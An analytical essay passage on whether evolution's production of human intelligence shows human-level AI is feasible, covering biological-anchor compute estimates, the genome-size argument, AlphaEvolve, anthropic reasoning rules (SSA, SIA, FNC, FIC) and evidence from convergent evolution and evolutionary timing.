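### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, rejected biological anchors altogether in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the amount of computation AI requires depends on how much its builders know. Evolution worked without any knowledge and used an enormous amount, but people who understood intelligence well could use far less, perhaps less than a human brain. Moravec had extrapolated hardware trends quite well, but he had no way to predict how knowledge would grow, or how much computation a given level of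 knowledge would save. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had no way to predict these either.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, which covered the dispute, Scott Alexander compared the method to a Victorian scientist using the growth of sailing ships to predict when spaceships will be built. The scientist might choose the size of the Moon as the target and extrapolate the trend in tonnage to get a date. But building a spaceship requires someone to invent suitable rockets, however large sailing ships become.

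One reply is that the anchors set limits and don't predict a particular method. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky accepts most of the weaknesses critics have pointed out but still finds the method useful for setting limits. If people can afford a wasteful route to AI by some date, they will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one by then. Engineers know more than evolution did, which makes the limit looser than necessary but still valid.

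Yudkowsky answered that the limit holds only if the wasteful route would work. He doubted that the neural networks of the time would reach human level just by getting larger. The evolution anchor looks stronger on this point than the others, because evolution did produce human intelligence. But a program that copies evolution needs a set of possible designs to search. Jennifer Lin points out in a review of Cotra's report that nobody knows how to specify a set that includes human-level AI and that a computer can search efficiently. Evolution searched genomes, from which cells build brains. If engineers search a set of designs that includes nothing as capable as a human brain, they will not find human-level AI even with 10^41 FLOP.

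Carl Shulman offered a different defense in the discussion of the essay, arguing that progress in AI software has depended mostly on hardware because researchers find good algorithms fairly soon after they have computers fast enough to run them. The trend in computing power would then be a reasonable guide to the pace of the whole field, including new ideas.

Events have supported parts of both positions. Alexander looked back at the dispute in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. AI had improved mainly through more computation and steady gains in efficiency, much as Cotra assumed, and the new kind of method that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. But Cotra's median date, around 2050, now looked about twenty years too late, and Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI sooner. Alexander traces most of the error to one input. Cotra expected better algorithms to make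 training about 30% more efficient each year, based mainly on a single study of image recognition, when the actual gain was about 200%. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure was 10^41.)

The evolution anchor had little to do with this error. Alexander found that removing every anchor except the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours or days, barely changed the forecast. Yudkowsky's objection is also mainly about dates. He agrees that human-level AI is possible and takes the human brain as proof. If he is right that good ideas can replace nearly all of evolution's computation, engineers could build human-level AI even if computers never become powerful enough to repeat evolution. The conclusion of the argument from evolutionary algorithms, that human-level AI is achievable, would then be true even though its premise about computing power was false.

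### Does a small genome mean a simple design?

Another argument that intelligence is easy to design relies on the size of the genome evolution produced rather than the computation evolution used. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes (3 billion pairs of chemical letters at two bits each), less than many video games. In 2010 Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, because so much of it is repetitive, and that about half of this concerned the brain. He compared the remaining 25 million bytes to a million lines of computer code, which a company can write.

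The genome works only inside a cell that already contains the machinery to read it, so its short length may understate how much information is needed to build a brain. Engineers would have to supply the equivalent of that machinery, although they might find a much simpler substitute.

A description can be short and complete but still very hard to find. A 128-bit password fits into 16 bytes, but someone guessing at random may need 10^38 attempts. Similarly, the size of the genome limits the length of the design, but not how much search it took to find it.

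In *What Is Thought?* (2004), the computer scientist Eric Baum argued that the mind works as well as it does because evolution compressed a great deal of knowledge about the world into a small program, and that finding such a program takes an enormous amount of computation. On this view, the genome is small because evolution used so much computation, so its size gives no reason to expect people to write an equally good program quickly.

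Baum also argued that evolution can't have searched by brute force. As Shulman and Bostrom report, he estimated very roughly that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Since 10^40 is about 2^133, trying every possibility with that many creatures would settle only 133 bits, or 66 letters of the genome, far fewer than the 200 million bits in Kurzweil's 25 million bytes. Natural selection must therefore have relied on something that made good designs much easier to find than by blind guessing.

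Baum thought that part of the answer was how the genome is organized. If genes control other genes in a well-arranged way, a small mutation can cause a large but coherent change. For example, biologists have made fruit flies grow eyes on their legs by switching on a single control gene there. A random change to such a genome is much more likely to produce something useful than a random change to a computer program, which usually makes the program crash.

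Some of that organization existed before the first neurons. If AI needs something equivalent, estimates that start with nervous systems leave out part of the computation. In 2008, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, considered the shorter period, starting with nervous systems, to be the relevant one. Engineers have alternatives to the genome, such as artificial neural networks. A small change to one connection in such a network normally changes its behavior only slightly, so engineers can improve it gradually and rarely break it.

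Cotra's genome anchor assumes a network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, and estimates that training it would take about 10^33 FLOP, 100 million times less than the evolution anchor. Most of the difference comes from assuming a better search. Natural selection acts only on how well an animal did overall, while gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, calculates for every number at once how a small change would affect the score. The low estimate therefore rests on the same assumption about how well engineers can search as premise 3 of the argument from problem difficulty.

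### AlphaEvolve and mutations that aren't random

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, shows how much a search can gain when something intelligent chooses the mutations. A person gives the system a program to improve and an automatic way to score it. Language models read some of the best earlier versions, with their scores, and propose changes to the code. The system runs and scores each new version, then keeps a varied population of good ones to build on.

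AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) that takes 48 multiplications of individual numbers and also works for complex numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve also improved the way Google assigns jobs to its computers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

DeepMind's earlier system of this kind, FunSearch, used weaker language models and needed millions of proposals to solve a problem. AlphaEvolve needed thousands and could work on much longer programs. The two systems differed in other ways too, but DeepMind's tests of AlphaEvolve with parts removed showed that intelligent proposals and selection both contributed. AlphaEvolve did worse when it used only a small language model, and when it always started again from the original program instead of building on its successes.

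This supports Turing's view that an experimenter who can see the cause of a weakness will search faster than random mutation. It is weaker evidence about how little computation engineers would need to evolve a mind, because AlphaEvolve works on problems where a computer can score each attempt automatically, and often quickly. Nobody has a comparable test for general intelligence, and each candidate machine would need its own education, as Turing's child machine would.

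AlphaEvolve's mutations also come from models trained on human writing and code, so its searches begin with knowledge that people took centuries to accumulate. Its low number of trials is therefore not an estimate of how much blind evolution could have saved. That number is better evidence for the argument from problem difficulty, in which engineers may use everything they know.

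## What our own existence is evidence for, 2012–2026

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom spend most of their 2012 paper on the objection that evolution's success on Earth can't show this. Every civilization will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether this happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000.

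Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to locate objects by their echoes. Like flight, sonar could have been missing from our planet, so finding it here is evidence that it evolves easily. If sonar exists on every planet with observers under one theory but on only 1% of them under another, and the two theories start out equally likely, finding sonar here makes the first theory 100 times as likely as the second. Finding that intelligence evolved here doesn't change the odds between theories of how easily it evolves, because observers were certain to find that under any of them.

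That last step assumes that observers exist and that you are one of them. Philosophers disagree about whether to treat this as given or as evidence.

### Ten people or a thousand

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person has a separate room, numbered from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 1,000, and can't communicate with anyone else. You are one of these people and know the setup, but not how the coin landed or, at first, your room number.

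Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from the people who actually exist. You would have found yourself in some room however the coin landed, so the probability of heads is still 1/2. Then you learn that your room is one of the first ten. This was certain if the coin landed heads, but had a probability of only 1/100 if it landed tails, because 10 of the 1,000 people would have such rooms. This likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 100/101.

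The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds a step at the start. You multiply the probability of each outcome by the number of people that outcome would put in your situation, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Before you know your room number, heads would put 10 people in your situation and tails would put 1,000, so the probability of heads is 10/1,010, or 1/101. Learning that your room is one of the first ten has the same likelihood ratio as before, which brings the odds back to even.

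| Probability of heads | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you learn your room number | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| After you learn that it is one of the first ten | 100/101 | 1/2 |

Shulman illustrates the reasoning behind SIA with a radio show that tosses a coin, then calls one number from the telephone directory on heads and 100 on tails. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. People who accept SIA think of existing as something like getting that call. Their opponents can reply that everyone in the directory existed before the toss, while there is no list of possible people waiting to be created.

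The rules also disagree about the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. How probable should she consider heads when she wakes? SSA gives 1/2, because she always knew she would wake. SIA gives 1/3, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails.

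In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Radford Neal (2006) defends the answer of 1/3. He imagines offering Beauty, at every awakening, a bet that pays $2 if the coin landed tails and costs $3 if heads. If she thinks heads has probability 1/2, she expects to lose 50 cents and should refuse. But if she always accepts, she wins $4 after tails and loses $3 after heads, for an average gain of 50 cents per experiment.

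### One planet in ten or one in a million

Two hypotheses that start at even odds show how the rules apply to evolution. The "easy" hypothesis is that human-level intelligence develops on one living planet in ten, and the "hard" hypothesis is that it develops on one in a million. With a trillion living planets, the first gives 100 billion civilizations and the second a million.

Under SSA, if you treat yourself as a random member of an evolved civilization, the odds stay even, because there would be civilizations on either hypothesis and everyone in them would find that intelligence had evolved. Under SIA, the odds become 100,000 to 1 in favor of the easy hypothesis, because 100,000 times as many people would be in your situation if it were true. Even if you started out thinking the hard hypothesis was a thousand times more likely, you would end up at 100 to 1 in favor of the easy one.

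Engineers who wanted to rerun evolution would need about 100,000 times as much compute under the hard hypothesis as under the easy one. If simulating evolution on each planet took 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's estimate, they would need about 10^42 FLOP under the easy hypothesis and 10^47 under the hard one.

The odds stay even under SSA only if the universe is large enough that observers would almost certainly exist on either hypothesis. In a universe with just 1,000 living planets, a civilization would almost certainly arise if intelligence is easy to evolve, but would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising if it is hard. Since we know at least one civilization exists, the odds move to about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the easy hypothesis. The table shows how this depends on the number of living planets.

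| Living planets in the universe | Chance of any civilization if easy | Chance of any civilization if hard | Shift toward easy under SSA | Shift toward easy under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | Almost 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | Almost 1 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 100,000 |
| 100 million | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 1 | 100,000 |

The objection therefore depends on the size of the universe. Neal estimates that the observable universe contains about 10^22 stars. If intelligence develops on only one living planet in 10^1000, the chance of a single civilization among those stars would be about 1 in 10^978, even if every star had a living planet. Our existence would practically refute that scenario unless the universe is vastly larger than the part we can observe.

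The universe may well be large enough for intelligence to evolve somewhere even if it is very hard to evolve, since many cosmological theories make the universe infinite. But suppose there is only a 50% chance that it is that large. Then the probability that anyone would exist is 1 if intelligence is easy to evolve and 1/2 if it is very hard, so even odds would shift to 2 to 1 in favor of easy. Under SSA, our existence therefore gives the evolutionary argument a little support, but only because we are unsure how big the universe is.

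### Late arrival and the empty sky

SIA supports the argument so strongly that almost no other evidence could outweigh it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that all the other evidence makes the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000 a trillion trillion times as probable as the hypothesis that it is not that hard to evolve. Even then, someone who accepts SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the second hypothesis.

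However, SIA weights hypotheses by the number of observers who see what we see, not by the number of civilizations. We see that humans evolved about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, there would be more civilizations but fewer late ones like ours. This favors an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes several billion years to evolve and does so fairly reliably, but not on every planet with life.

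We also see no sign of other civilizations. Neal calculates that a species spreading at 1% of the speed of light could reach most of the galaxy in about 10 million years. If civilizations were common and often spread, one of them would probably have reached Earth before humans evolved. Hanson called whatever prevents this the Great Filter. An early filter stops most planets from reaching our stage, for example because life rarely begins. A late filter stops civilizations like ours from spreading, perhaps because they destroy themselves or travel between stars is impractical.

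In a simple model, Neal works out how an empty sky limits the preference for easy intelligence. Let p be the chance that a planet like ours produces someone like you if nobody interferes, and let n be the expected number of other civilizations that would have interfered. The chance that nobody did is e^(−n), so the chance that you exist and see an empty sky is

p × e^(−n)

Anything that makes intelligence more common raises p and n in the same proportion. The product is highest at n = 1. It falls to about a quarter of its peak if intelligence is ten times rarer, and to about a thousandth if it is ten times more common. So people who accept SIA should expect intelligence to be about as common as it can be without making contact likely. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, reaches a similar result for civilizations that expand between galaxies. SIA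 favors a high rate of such civilizations, but our existence at this point in cosmic history limits how high that rate can be.

A strong late filter relaxes this limit, because civilizations could be common without any reaching us. Under SIA, someone who initially gives such explanations a probability of only 0.1% should end up strongly preferring them to the view that intelligence is rare. Without SIA, the empty sky is much weaker evidence for a late filter. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites an estimate that scientists' uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude, so an early filter could easily explain what we see.

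A late filter would be bad news for people because it would still be ahead of us. In *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) applied SIA, SSA and Neal's rule to the filter and found that all three make human extinction more likely than people would otherwise think, though SSA gives different results with some parameters. According to Grace's summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, SIA has this effect because it favors worlds with many people at our stage. Past filters are small in those worlds, so the filters still to come must be large.

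Shulman and Bostrom report that Grace also applied this reasoning to AI. Advanced AI should be better than people at overcoming the obstacles to interstellar travel, so if something nearly always stops civilizations from spreading, AI that could cross between stars is less likely to be feasible. SIA could therefore support the evolutionary argument's premise while counting against the most powerful kinds of AI. It would have less bearing on human-level AI, which might be no better at interstellar travel than we are.

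### The simulation argument

All this assumes that the old, empty galaxy we see is real. Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument gives a reason to doubt it. Advanced civilizations might be able to simulate human brains on computers. If such simulations are conscious, simulated people with experiences like ours could outnumber those who evolved by many orders of magnitude, in which case we would probably be simulated too.

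Someone who rejects SIA can avoid this conclusion by doubting that anyone ever runs so many simulations. That is much harder under SIA, because you multiply even a small probability that the simulations exist by the enormous number of people in them.

The possibility of simulated people changes what the self-indication assumption (SIA) implies about evolution. The number of simulated people depends mostly on how much of the universe's computing resources advanced civilizations control. Once they control most of those resources, extra civilizations add few observers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not so rare that most of the resources go unclaimed.

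They don't apply this to a comparison between rates such as one planet in ten and one in a million, but there it could remove nearly all of SIA's preference for the higher rate. If a galaxy has even a billion planets with life, a rate of one in a million still gives it a thousand civilizations, probably enough to use all its resources. A rate of one in 10^1000 remains practically ruled out.

Simulations of people like us also weaken the case for a late filter, since only civilizations that got past the filter could run them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* models how alien civilizations appear and spread. In the discussion of the paper, one modeler writes that SIA no longer implies doom once the model includes such simulations.

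Shulman and Bostrom add that SIA and the simulation argument together directly support the feasibility of AI, because advanced AI would make it easier to produce very large simulated populations. That inference doesn't depend on how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so anyone who accepts it hardly needs the evolutionary argument.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Many people reject SIA because it leads to strong conclusions from little evidence. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) retells Bostrom's best-known example, the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two equally good theories, one on which the universe contains a trillion observers and one on which it contains a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who accepts SIA announces that the second theory is a trillion trillion times as likely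 as the first, and goes on believing it even if the experiment favors the first.

Some people use this kind of reasoning seriously. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* argues that we probably live in a universe where life can spread from star to star, because such a universe would have a billion times as many civilizations as one where it can't.

Infinite worlds are a bigger problem for SIA. If you give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA implies you should be certain that you live in one. It then no longer favors easy intelligence, at least on a simple count, because an infinite universe contains infinitely many civilizations whether intelligence develops on one planet in ten or one in 10^1000. Comparing the two requires a further rule for weighting infinitely many observers. A rule based on observers per unit volume of space would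 restore the factor of 100,000 in the smaller example, but physicists and philosophers haven't agreed on a rule.

Neal replies that the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment combines two questions on which theories can disagree, how large the universe is and how densely observers occur in it. He sees no clear way to settle the first, partly because nobody has a good basis for judging how plausible a large universe was to begin with. On the second, he thinks SIA gives the right answer. How hard it is for intelligence to evolve is a question of the second kind.

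He supports this with a thought experiment about companions. Imagine that a dozen intelligent beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star, whatever happens on its planets. In the example, civilizations arise on either one living planet in ten or one in a million, and the beings in our Sun don't know at first whether the Earth has one. Discovering us is ordinary evidence for them, as sonar is for us, and it moves their odds to 100,000 to 1 in favor of the easy hypothesis.

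Now we meet them, and both sides share everything they know. Neal argues that the two sides should then agree. They do under SIA, but under SSA, if each side counts only its own kind as observers, we stay at even odds while they are at 100,000 to 1.

A defender of SSA can restore agreement by having both sides count people and plasma beings together, but then the answer depends on how many plasma beings there are. Both sides get even odds if there are far fewer plasma beings than people on planets, and 100,000 to 1 if there are trillions around every star. Neal finds this unacceptable, because the number of plasma beings has nothing to do with how easily intelligence evolves on planets.

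I would not say this refutes SSA, but it undermines the idea that rejecting SIA is the cautious option.

### Who counts as an observer?

The plasma beings illustrate the main objection to SSA, which is that its answers depend on the reference class and nobody has a principled way to choose one. In the coin-toss case, the probability of heads rises to 100/101 only if the class includes people in rooms 11 to 1,000. If it includes only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability stays at 1/2.

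SSA also leads to the Doomsday Argument. You are roughly the 60 billionth human to be born. A birth rank that low is fairly ordinary if there will only ever be a few hundred billion people, but very unusual if people settle the galaxy and there are eventually hundreds of trillions. So under SSA you should raise your estimate of the chance that humanity will die out early. SIA cancels this effect, because it raises the probability of the larger population by the same factor.

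Neal considers the Doomsday Argument absurd, mainly because its answer changes with the reference class. Bostrom has compared choosing a reference class to choosing prior probabilities, which also differ from person to person. Neal replies that prior probabilities express beliefs about the world and a reference class doesn't, so the choice of class shouldn't affect what anyone believes about the facts.

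The choice of reference class also matters for the evolutionary argument. Shulman and Bostrom use classes such as humans or evolved intelligent beings, so everyone in the class finds that intelligence evolved. They don't consider a class that includes all animals. Animals with human-level intelligence would make up about 100,000 times as large a share of that class on the easy hypothesis as on the hard one. Finding that you are human would then favor the easy hypothesis by that factor, as it would under SIA. Armstrong notes more generally that SSA's results get closer to SIA's as the reference class grows.

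One argument for leaving insects out of the reference class is that they can't wonder how hard it is to evolve intelligence, so nobody who asks could have been an insect. But the same reasoning could shrink the class to people who know exactly what you know. If the universe is large enough to contain such people whichever theory is true, you could then learn nothing from sonar or any other observation, because everyone in the class has made the same observation.

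That would be a serious problem, and it is Bostrom's main reason for wanting something like SSA. In a large enough universe, someone makes every possible observation, including misleading ones. To learn from an experiment, you have to assume that your result is probably typical of the results people get, and that requires some set of people to compare yourself with.

### Neal's rule: use everything you remember

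Neal proposes a rule, Full Non-Indexical Conditioning (FNC), that uses no reference classes. You take account of everything you remember, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher. But you use only the fact that someone with those memories exists, not the further fact that this person is you.

In the coin-toss case, each person created has some tiny chance ε of having exactly your memories. The chance that someone does is about 10ε after heads and 1,000ε after tails, so tails is 100 times as likely, which matches the result under the self-indication assumption (SIA). By the same calculation, our existence favors intelligent life evolving on one planet in ten over one in a million by 100,000 to 1.

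FNC avoids some odd results. There are about 10^21 times as many bacteria on Earth as people. Under SSA, if your reference class is all intelligent beings, the fact that you are not a bacterium counts by a factor of 10^21 against the theory that bacteria are intelligent. Under FNC, this fact makes no difference, because whether bacteria are intelligent doesn't affect how likely it is that someone has your memories.

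Neal's rule, FNC, stops favoring easy intelligence if the universe is so large that someone has your memories whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. To estimate how large that is, Neal supposes that each of the brain's 10^11 neurons stores one bit. That allows about 10^(30 billion) different sets of memories, while the observable universe could contain at most about 10^42 observers. So FNC works for any universe even remotely close in size to the observable one, but not for an infinite one. Neal recommends ignoring infinity until people understand it better. He doesn't discuss AI, but his rule would support the evolutionary argument about as much as SIA does if the universe is finite, and hardly at all if it is infinite.

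Even in a finite universe, our existence may not be evidence that the steps that matter for AI are likely. Neal considers one factor, such as the chance that single-celled life evolves into multicellular life, and starts with an average estimate of 0.111. Taking our existence into account raises this to 0.137 if civilizations never interfere with each other, but leaves it at 0.111 in his model with a high potential for interference. We see no other civilizations, which limits how common intelligence can be overall, and many other factors could explain why it is that common.

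Engineers care mainly about how hard it was to evolve brains, and by the same reasoning our existence might be little evidence about that step in particular. However, Neal's result depends on a fairly narrow prior for the factor, with a 95% range of about 0.04 to 0.25. If you seriously considered a chance of 1 in 10^1000 for evolving brains, our existence would still be overwhelming evidence against it under FNC in a finite universe of ordinary size.

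### Armstrong's rule: decide without the probability

Armstrong argues that probability is the wrong tool for these cases, and asks what people should do instead. In the coin-toss case, suppose everyone can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. They are all in the same position before they know their room numbers, so they will all make the same choice. The highest price worth paying depends on what they care about:

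- **The total for everyone.** At price x, tails brings 1,000 people a gain of 1 − x each, and heads costs 10 people x each. These balance when 1,000(1 − x) = 10x, so people should pay up to 100/101 of a pound, or about 99p. They bet as if they accepted SIA.
- **The average per person.** Tails brings an average gain of 1 − x, and heads an average loss of x. These balance at 50p, so people bet as if they accepted SSA.

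Selfish people may bet either way, depending on whether they would count an identical person who existed in their place as themselves. For the same reason, Neal's bet with Sleeping Beauty shows only that she should accept if she wants to make the most money over all her awakenings, not that heads has a probability of 1/3.

On this view, the presumptuous philosopher may be reasonable. If he cares about everyone's total welfare, he should bet heavily on the larger universe, because a trillion trillion times as many philosophers will win the bet if he is right. If he is selfish in the usual sense, he should bet at even odds.

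Armstrong doesn't apply this to the evolutionary argument, but the consequences are fairly clear. Suppose a civilization is deciding how much to spend preparing for human-level AI. Its values affect how it should weigh the hypotheses, but not how likely its engineers are to succeed. If its people care about total welfare across the universe, they should give the easy hypothesis 100,000 times as much weight, because if it is true, 100,000 times as many civilizations would face the same decision and make the same choice. If they care about average welfare, they should use the original odds.

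In the comments on *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Bostrom's co-author on the 2012 paper agrees that SIA and Armstrong's approach with total welfare both point to roughly the highest rate of civilizations that the empty sky allows. Another comment describes a case where the two approaches differ. In one theory, life is certain on Earth and impossible elsewhere, and in the other, every planet has a 50% chance of life. SIA favors the first theory by 2 to 1, because it makes people in exactly our situation twice as likely. Armstrong's approach favors the second, because it has far more civilizations that reason as we do.

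For the evolutionary argument, this means SIA mainly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily in Earth-like conditions. That would be enough if engineers could reproduce whatever was special about those conditions.

### Full Indexical Conditioning

The most recent proposal, Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC), is close to SSA. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) develop it in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* from an idea that Neal had mentioned and set aside. Under FIC, a reasoner takes account of both the fact that someone with her exact memories exists and the fact that she, out of all observers, is that person.

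If there are M observers, the chance that one of them has Alice's memories is about εM, and the chance of drawing her from among them is 1/M. The product is ε, whatever the value of M, as long as there is at least one observer. So the number of observers cancels, and what remains is the chance that there are any at all. For N suitable planets that each produce observers with probability q, this is

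1 − (1 − q)^N

On this calculation, our existence is evidence against values of q much below 1/N but provides almost no information about larger ones. With a million suitable planets, it would rule out a chance of one in a billion but barely help distinguish one in ten from one in a hundred thousand. SSA gives the same results when the reference class is evolved civilizations.

Brewer and colleagues think FNC is as presumptuous as SIA. Suppose Alice starts out thinking that the chance of life beginning on a suitable planet is equally likely to be any power of ten, down to some very small limit. Under FNC, her existence alone would make her 99.9% sure that the chance is above one in a thousand, even if she had spent her whole life in a cell and knew nothing about astronomy.

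They also argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the conclusions, provided the class is wide enough for the question. If Alice was born in Wales, that is evidence that Welsh people are a large share of whatever population she compares herself with. The formula changes if she compares herself with everyone in the United Kingdom and North America instead of just Wales and the United States. But the Welsh share of the wider population is the British share multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain, so her birthplace is evidence about both.

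This may not protect their result about intelligence. To address how often life leads to intelligence, the class should arguably include animals on planets where intelligence never evolved. Their formula would then favor easy intelligence in proportion to the share of animals that are intelligent. In the example comparing one planet in ten with one in a million, it would favor easy intelligence by 100,000 to 1. Brewer and colleagues define "observer" only vaguely and don't consider this case or AI.

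If the reference class includes only intelligent observers, FIC supports the evolutionary argument no more than SSA does. The argument's defenders then need evidence that observers would not inevitably find, such as clever animals outside our own ancestry and the dates of major evolutionary steps.

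## Evidence from Earth's history on how hard intelligence was to evolve

Anyone who asks how hard intelligence was to evolve will find that every necessary step happened at least once among their own ancestors. Nothing guarantees that a step also happened in other lineages or at a particular time, so whether it did can be evidence of difficulty even for people who accept the Self-Sampling Assumption. People who accept the Self-Indication Assumption need this evidence less, because they already strongly favor the view that intelligence evolves easily.

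Repeats are usually the stronger evidence. Suppose a step has an expected wait of β years, and other lineages had τ years in which to take it. In Carter's model, the chance that at least one of them did is

1 − e^(−τ/β)

If τ is 500 million years, the chance of a second case is 63% when the expected wait is also 500 million years, but only 0.05% when it is a trillion years. A second case therefore favors the shorter wait by more than 1,000 to 1. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) uses this reasoning to set aside multicellular life, which evolved more than 40 times and so can't have needed extraordinary luck.

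### Intelligence in other animals

Biologists call the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages convergent evolution. Shulman and Bostrom list several animals whose intelligence seems to have evolved separately from ours:

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
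| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, passing on ways of using them, deceiving thieves about hidden food |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, recognizing themselves in mirrors |

Learning, memory and tool use evolved several times in separate lineages. A captive crow named Betty, for example, bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The octopus is the most striking case, because its last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, from which earthworms also descend. If evolution had needed extraordinary luck to get from that creature to these abilities, it would be very surprising for this to have happened several times. Shulman concludes that reaching this level of intelligence took no hard step much later than the Cambrian period,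 which began about 540 million years ago.

### Luck that all clever animals share

Separate lineages can evolve the same trait because of one lucky change in their common ancestor. For example, eyes evolved many times, but all eyes use proteins called opsins, and animals with eyes share control genes such as PAX6 that their common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an obscure feature of the ancestral worm's nervous system could have made later intelligence possible in the same way. Even if that feature was extremely improbable, we would still find clever animals in several of the lineages that inherited it.

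Neurons could be such a feature. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, though some biologists now think that comb jellies, which resemble jellyfish, evolved theirs separately. Lucky planetary conditions, such as the right geology, would also have helped every lineage, but they are unlikely to matter for AI because engineers don't need the right geology to evolve anything.

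Another doubt is whether these animals' intelligence could be extended to the human level. Chess programs beat people at chess, but nobody can turn one into a general intelligence by improving it a little. An octopus's brain might have similar limits, although octopuses can do a much wider range of things than a chess program can.

The biologist Ernst Mayr considered human-level intelligence very improbable because only one of the about 50 billion species that have lived on Earth has evolved it. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that there may be many routes to intelligence, so the total chance could be high even if each route is unlikely.

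Humans may also have prevented human-level intelligence from evolving a second time. Our ancestors became the dominant tool users, and all other hominins, such as Neanderthals, are extinct. If the first species to reach this level usually stops others from reaching it, most civilizations will be alone on their planets even where intelligence evolves easily. Mills and colleagues add that human-like intelligence might have evolved several times among our extinct relatives. The lack of a second case is therefore weak evidence that the last step was hard, but it also leaves no direct evidence from convergent evolution that the step was easy.

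### Did dinosaurs hold back intelligence?

Crows, elephants and people might all owe their intelligence to the asteroid that wiped out most dinosaurs. Some people cite charts of the encephalization quotient, which is an animal's brain size divided by the brain size expected for its body weight. The charts seem to show no increase through the age of dinosaurs, from about 250 million to 66 million years ago, and then an increase immediately after the asteroid hit. If dinosaurs kept other animals from becoming more intelligent, a typical planet might remain in that state until it became uninhabitable.

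The charts are weak evidence for this. They draw on old research, and an increase after the extinction doesn't show that dinosaurs had been holding other animals back. They also cover only vertebrates. Octopuses' soft bodies rarely fossilize, so we may never learn how their brain size changed. The extinction also probably affected life in the sea differently from life on land.

The extinction of the dinosaurs may still have helped intelligence evolve by giving mammals and birds new ways to live. In that case, crows and elephants are weaker evidence that intelligence evolves on most planets, but they are just as useful as evidence about AI. Dinosaurs could have stopped mammals from evolving better brains by eating them or competing with them, but engineers building AI don't face those obstacles.

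### How rare do the dates make intelligence?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the dates of major evolutionary steps to estimate how long they take on average. Their full model has four steps: the origin of life, the eukaryotic cell (the complex cell found in all animals and plants), sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence. In their main example, the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and remains habitable for 5.2 billion years in total. Life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotic cells 1.8 billion years ago and sex 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence is recent enough to be dated to the present.

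The calculation works as follows:

1. Assume that each step has a constant chance of happening per year once the previous step is complete.
2. Treat every power of ten as equally likely for the expected wait, from about five minutes, roughly the time a fast bacterium takes to divide, to 10^19 years.
3. For each combination of expected waits, calculate how likely the observed dates are. Divide this by the chance of completing every step before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, because nobody would observe a failure.
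4. Use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each combination.

Dividing in the third step accounts for observation selection. As the expected waits get longer, the chance of the observed dates and the chance of finishing in time shrink in the same proportion, so the result levels off above zero. The dates can therefore rule out very short waits but not very long ones.

The table shows the resulting total probability of the combinations that give a planet like Earth at least the stated chance of completing all the steps.

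| Steps in the model | At least 1 in 100, before using the dates | At least 1 in 100, after | At least 1 in 10^12, after | At least 1 in 10^24, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% | 68% |
| Life, eukaryotic cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 6% | 30% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |

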